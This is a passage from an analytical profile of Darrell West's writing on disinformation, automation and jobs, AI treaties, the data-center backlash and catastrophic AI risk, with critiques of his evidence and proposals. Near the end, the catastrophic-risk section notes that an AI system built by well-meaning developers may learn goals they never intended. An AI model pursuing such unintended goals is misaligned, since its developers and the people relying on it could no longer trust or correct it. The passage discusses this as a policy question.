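Between June and November 2024, West published five pieces with "disinformation" or "misinformation" in their titles. One, written with Kamarck, was about the Electoral College. Three others dealt with the election itself or with assassination rumors, and the fifth was about false stories after a hurricane. In March 2025 he wrote about false claims concerning Social Security. Disinformation is harder to study than the campaign ads in *Air Wars* because those ads had known sponsors, while a false story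 online may have no identifiable author.

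## Books and essays on artificial intelligence and work

West was writing about AI and jobs by October 2015, when he published *What happens if robots take the jobs?* It opens with an e-mail exchange between his assistant and "Amy", a software program that was trying to arrange a meeting on someone else's behalf and kept sending e-mails all weekend. West asked how people who were out of work for a long time would get health care and a pension if machines could do both office and factory work.

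His book *The Future of Work*, which he launched at Brookings on May 14, 2018, is a longer answer to the same question.

### The argument of *The Future of Work*

The argument, which West had largely set out in the 2015 paper, goes like this:

1. Robots and AI let companies produce as much as before with fewer people, so there may be fewer conventional jobs.
2. Americans get many of their benefits, including health insurance and pensions, through a job.
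3. People who are out of work for long therefore lose much more than their wages, and those with few skills will find it hardest to get one of the new jobs.
4. Society should therefore provide benefits outside full-time work, support training throughout life, and rethink what counts as a job.

West calls the arrangement in the second step a social contract, meaning the benefits and protections that society ties to having a job. The book also covers political risks. In its launch summary, Brookings asked whether economic disruption would produce "a chaotic era of Trumpism on steroids" and warned that polarization would make remedies harder to adopt. Polarization is a problem for West's program because a government that struggles to pass ordinary laws is unlikely to rebuild the whole benefits system.

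The first step is the most doubtful, because estimates of the share of jobs that automation would displace varied too widely to offer much guidance for policy. At the time of the launch, they ranged from 14 percent, by the OECD, to 54 percent, by the European think tank Bruegel, according to Job Market Monitor's *The Future of Work* (2018). In 2015 West had relied on an estimate by Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who looked at 702 occupations and concluded that 47 percent of American workers had a high probability of seeing their jobs automated within 20 years. That figure leaves out any new jobs.

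West also cited the official forecast, which pointed the other way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the United States to add 15.6 million jobs between 2012 and 2022, about 5 million of them in health care and social assistance. It expected manufacturing to lose 550,000. West thought the bureau was probably underestimating the disruption, since its projections made few assumptions about new technology. (He also described the 15.6 million as growth of about 0.5 percent a year in the labor force. That would require a labor force of about 300 million, nearly the whole population, so he probably mixed up two different projections.)

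The bureau had projected about 161 million jobs for 2022, but it later counted about 164 million for that year, despite the pandemic. Automation did not shrink total employment in the years just after West wrote. That doesn't refute him, because the Oxford estimate covers 20 years and AI has improved greatly since 2022.

Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. He described a business owner whose sales had grown from $100 million to $250 million with the same 500 workers, thanks partly to robots. Sales per worker rose, but the workforce did not shrink. West also quoted a comparison between Google, which had about 55,000 employees, and AT&T, which had more than ten times as many in the 1960s. The comparison shows that a company can now become very valuable without hiring many people, but not that the whole economy needs fewer workers.

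Not all of his remedies depend on this forecast. If people change jobs more often or do more freelance work, they have good reason to want health insurance that doesn't come from an employer. The same goes for training. Paying people for activities that don't now count as jobs is a much bigger step, and the case for it is much stronger if conventional jobs are running out.

In 2015 West proposed several ways to support people outside full-time work:

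- a basic income, meaning a regular payment that doesn't depend on having a job
- changes to the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low earners
- accounts that people could draw on for education and retraining throughout their lives
- wider profit-sharing by companies
- credits toward benefits for people who do worthwhile volunteer work

These proposals would help different people. Profit-sharing does nothing for someone without an employer. The tax credit goes to people with earnings, so West would have to change it substantially for it to help the long-term unemployed. A basic income would reach them but would cost the most.

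### *Turning Point* and the call for treaties

West's next book on AI grew out of his work with John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. In April 2018 the two published the paper *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the World*, which *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* lists in English, Chinese and Arabic versions. Their book *Turning Point* followed in 2020. It covers jobs as well as health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and national defense.

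Allen and West think AI could turn out very well or very badly, and that the outcome will depend most on public policy. They discussed this with Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare in an interview that Brookings rebroadcast as *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020). West expanded on their recommendations in Andy Fitch's interview *Pivotal Decisions Made Along the Way*.

One recommendation is that programmers annotate their code as they write it. An AI system may have millions of lines of code, too many for even an expert to follow, and notes on the key decisions would let outsiders see what value judgments went into it. The notes could also help investigators find the cause of an accident. This would work well for conventional software, but a modern AI model learns most of its behavior from data, and its programmers often don't know why it gives a particular answer. They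 could use notes to explain why they chose the data and the training method, but not what the model had learned.

West's proposal for independent audits is better suited to such systems, because an auditor can test what a model does without understanding how it works. He suggested that outside firms check a product for harmful effects before it is widely used, and that developers test it locally first and monitor the results for different groups of people. He also wanted to apply anti-discrimination law to AI, and argued that a system that discriminates should face penalties as a person would. It is hard to see how anyone could punish software, so in practice the penalty would have to fall on the company that made or used it.

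West told Fitch that driverless cars need more uniform rules across the 50 states, since a manufacturer can't build one model for Montana and another for Illinois. He also wanted the country to invest in education well beyond age 25, with workers learning new skills at 30, 40, 50 and 60.

On March 24, 2021, Allen and West extended their argument to international policy in an essay, *It Is Time to Negotiate Global Treaties on Artificial Intelligence*. The case for treaties follows fairly naturally from the book, since American audits and anti-discrimination laws don't restrict other countries' weapons. Four weeks after the essay, they appeared together again in a Brookings webinar, *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence*. In a Reddit question-and-answer session to promote the book, West said a hundred drones might one day swarm an aircraft carrier, and credited Allen with the idea of "hyperwar",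 meaning fast, automated warfare.

AI treaties face two difficulties, both of which West had recognized in other contexts. The first is that much AI is "dual-use", meaning that the same system can do good or harm. He told the Reddit audience that it is hard to regulate the bad uses without hurting the good ones. A treaty has the same problem, and its inspectors would have to find software instead of missiles. The second difficulty is rivalry. West told Fitch that America must not get "left behind in the international AI competition", and named China as a country with a more systematic approach. The countries that most need to agree on limits also have the most to gain from ignoring them, which is a reason both to have a treaty and to doubt that it will work. However, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits to nuclear weapons while they were rivals.

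Between 2021 and 2023, West continued to write about AI in shorter pieces on employee surveillance, fraud detection in government programs, responsible use of AI by federal agencies, and how Google's Bard compared with ChatGPT. He also debated Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has warned about the harm automation can do to workers, in Open to Debate's *Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good?* (2022).

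### Job losses and "robot relations"

West's forecasts about jobs have varied. In 2015 he asked what would happen if society needed fewer workers. When *Turning Point* came out, he told a Reddit audience that he didn't expect the country to run out of jobs. He thought AI was more likely to help people do their work better, though machines would take some jobs, especially at entry level. He told a college student, "If you develop skills of data analytics, you will always have a job."

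By 2025 West was more worried. In July he published an essay on ways to help workers who lose their jobs because of AI, and in a November interview with CNN (2025) he said such losses were already happening. They had started with routine and administrative work, he said, but were spreading to professional jobs. AI could read X-rays, research legal cases and review academic literature. It could also analyze data, which makes his earlier advice to the student look much less safe. West noted that people used to recommend learning to code, but technology companies were now laying off programmers.

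The evidence in the interview is mixed. West said that several technology companies had attributed layoffs to AI, and that at least a third of the people they laid off were software engineers. These job losses are real, but a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, for instance because it had hired too many people. His example of radiologists shows what AI can do, but he gave no figure for how many had lost work. He did recognize the need for better data, and he applauded Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner for introducing a bill that would make large companies and government agencies report AI's effects on jobs every three months.

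After writing about layoffs, West wrote about the workplace in *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments*, which Brookings published in July 2026. The essay followed that year's John Hazen White Forum on Public Policy at Brookings. West expects AI to create some new jobs, such as managing AI agents, supervising robots and designing tools that people without technical training can use. He also thinks human resources departments will need to add "robot relations", with staff from both HR and IT.

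A robot relations department would help decide which tasks to automate and deal with employees' frustrations with AI assistants. It would also handle complaints that an algorithm is biased or that someone's pay doesn't reflect the work they now do alongside a robot. Companies will have to handle these problems somehow, and West is right that the usual HR office isn't well equipped to judge an algorithm. But he goes too far when he predicts that employees' concerns "no longer will center on fellow workers", because people will still have managers. An employee who complains about a biased algorithm also has a complaint against whoever chose to use it, and a department whose job is to make automation run smoothly may not be the best judge of that complaint. West lists "human resistance to technological change" among the things the department should address, much as the safe cities paper listed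 public resistance among the obstacles to surveillance technology.

West sees "a real risk" that unemployment will rise in the longer run and cause social unrest if AI takes many jobs, especially entry-level ones. His answer is still to change the definition of work, as the table shows.

| | 2015 paper | Reddit session for *Turning Point* | CNN (2025) and July 2026 essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
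| Income and benefits | Basic income, tax credits, profit-sharing | Pay and benefits for new kinds of work, perhaps through national family leave | Basic incomes |
| Training | Accounts for lifetime education | Courses at 30, 40, 50 and 60 | Job retraining, support for lifelong learning |
| Activities to reward | Volunteering | Parenting, caretaking, recognized volunteering | Parenting, caregiving, the arts |

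West argues that paying people for such activities would reward important work and also keep unemployment at "more politically acceptable levels". The second reason is weaker, because the official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for a job and so already excludes a parent who stays at home and isn't looking. Calling that parent a worker would barely change the number of unemployed. The rate would fall noticeably only if people who had lost their jobs took the payment and stopped looking for new ones, which might be a decent outcome, depending on the size of the payment.

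The July essay also mentions a 30-hour week and sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by governments. West offers these and basic incomes as ideas to consider, and gives no amounts. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other programs. Under a 30-hour week, someone who now works 40 hours would lose a quarter of their pay if their hourly wage stayed the same. If their weekly pay stayed the same, each hour would cost the employer a third more, which would add to the incentive to replace workers with robots.

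### Data centers and the AI backlash

In a May 2025 essay, *The Coming AI Backlash Will Shape Future Regulation*, West predicted political trouble for AI. Much of what he has since written with his colleague Nicol Turner Lee concerns the data centers that AI companies need, where that trouble has been most visible. Their January 2026 essay, *Why Community Benefit Agreements Are Necessary for Data Centers*, recommends responding with agreements in which a developer promises a community such things as jobs or money for local services, usually in return for its support.

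*Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which West and Turner Lee published at Brookings ten weeks before the vote, describes candidates of both parties attacking each other over data centers. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an ad calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers". Governor Greg Abbott of Texas endorsed an audit of data center development after his opponent accused him of being too sympathetic to the centers. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had generally supported data centers but issued an order restricting them after his Republican opponent criticized him.

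The essay returns to the subject of *Air Wars*, but this time West uses a Washington Post analysis instead of his own. The Post examined candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 and found that comments about data centers went from mostly positive to clearly negative. Republicans were more negative than Democrats.

West and Turner Lee also used polls to argue that the public had moved from cautious optimism to outright opposition. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found 44 percent in favor of building data centers and 42 percent against. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent did not think building them "at a rapid rate" was a good thing. The questions differ, since a person can support data centers and still want them built more slowly. Opinion probably did get worse, given how the candidates behaved, but the two polls can't show by how much. The 2026 survey gives a better idea of the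 reasons, as 77 percent worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates and only 14 percent were willing to live near one.

In the essay, West and Turner Lee think data centers attract so much anger because many people are really worried about AI taking jobs, about billionaires' influence and about having no say in any of it. These people can't do much to stop a company from releasing a new model, but they can fight a nearby data center because it needs local permits. If West and Turner Lee are right, community benefit agreements can only partly reduce the anger, since lower electric bills or money for a school won't do much for someone who fears losing an office job to AI.

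West and Turner Lee take the public's concerns seriously, but they also worry that the backlash could harm the economy. If prominent supporters of data centers lost their elections, more politicians might back pauses like New York's. That could hurt technology companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and a stock market that depends heavily on a few of them. West's 2025 prediction has held up well so far, since the Texas audit, the Pennsylvania order and the New York pause all followed from public opposition.

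### Catastrophic risk

Asked in the Reddit session for *Turning Point* about Elon Musk's warnings of catastrophic risk from AI, West called them "overblown". He thought bias, unfairness, a lack of transparency and threats to human safety were reasons to fear AI, but he did not worry about robots enslaving people. He expected that AI would not become conscious for generations, and that it would be "a long time" before a general AI could perform well across many different tasks.

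The last forecast turned out to be wrong. Within about five years, general-purpose models could write software, research legal cases and analyze data, and West was warning CNN's viewers about what AI could do in each of these areas. The mistake matters because treating general AI as a distant prospect had made it easier to concentrate on more immediate problems.

Another participant asked how developers could keep an advanced system's goals in line with their own. West recommended building ethics into the design, hiring ethicists and setting up internal reviews. Those steps can stop a company from building something harmful on purpose or through carelessness. They don't solve the technical problem in the question, which is that a system built by well-meaning developers may still learn a goal they never intended. When someone else asked which agency could halt a company's dangerous AI project,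 West explained that different agencies oversee AI in different industries. He said some rules might need to apply across industries but did not call for a new agency.

He was less dismissive with Fitch, telling him that people would stay in control of AI if governments took the right steps to make it transparent and fair.

In September 2026 West hosted an episode of the TechTank podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Galston, a Brookings scholar. Brookings also published a written roundtable that month, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, by scholars from across the institution. Hosting the episode suggests that West thought the risk worth discussing, but he may not have agreed with either guest.

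It is unclear whether West still thinks Musk's warnings are overblown, because his essays from that summer don't discuss whether people could lose control of AI. In the one on data centers, he and Turner Lee write that AI has become "an existential threat for many individuals", but they are describing public fears about jobs and being left behind. The July essay is about unemployment and unrest.
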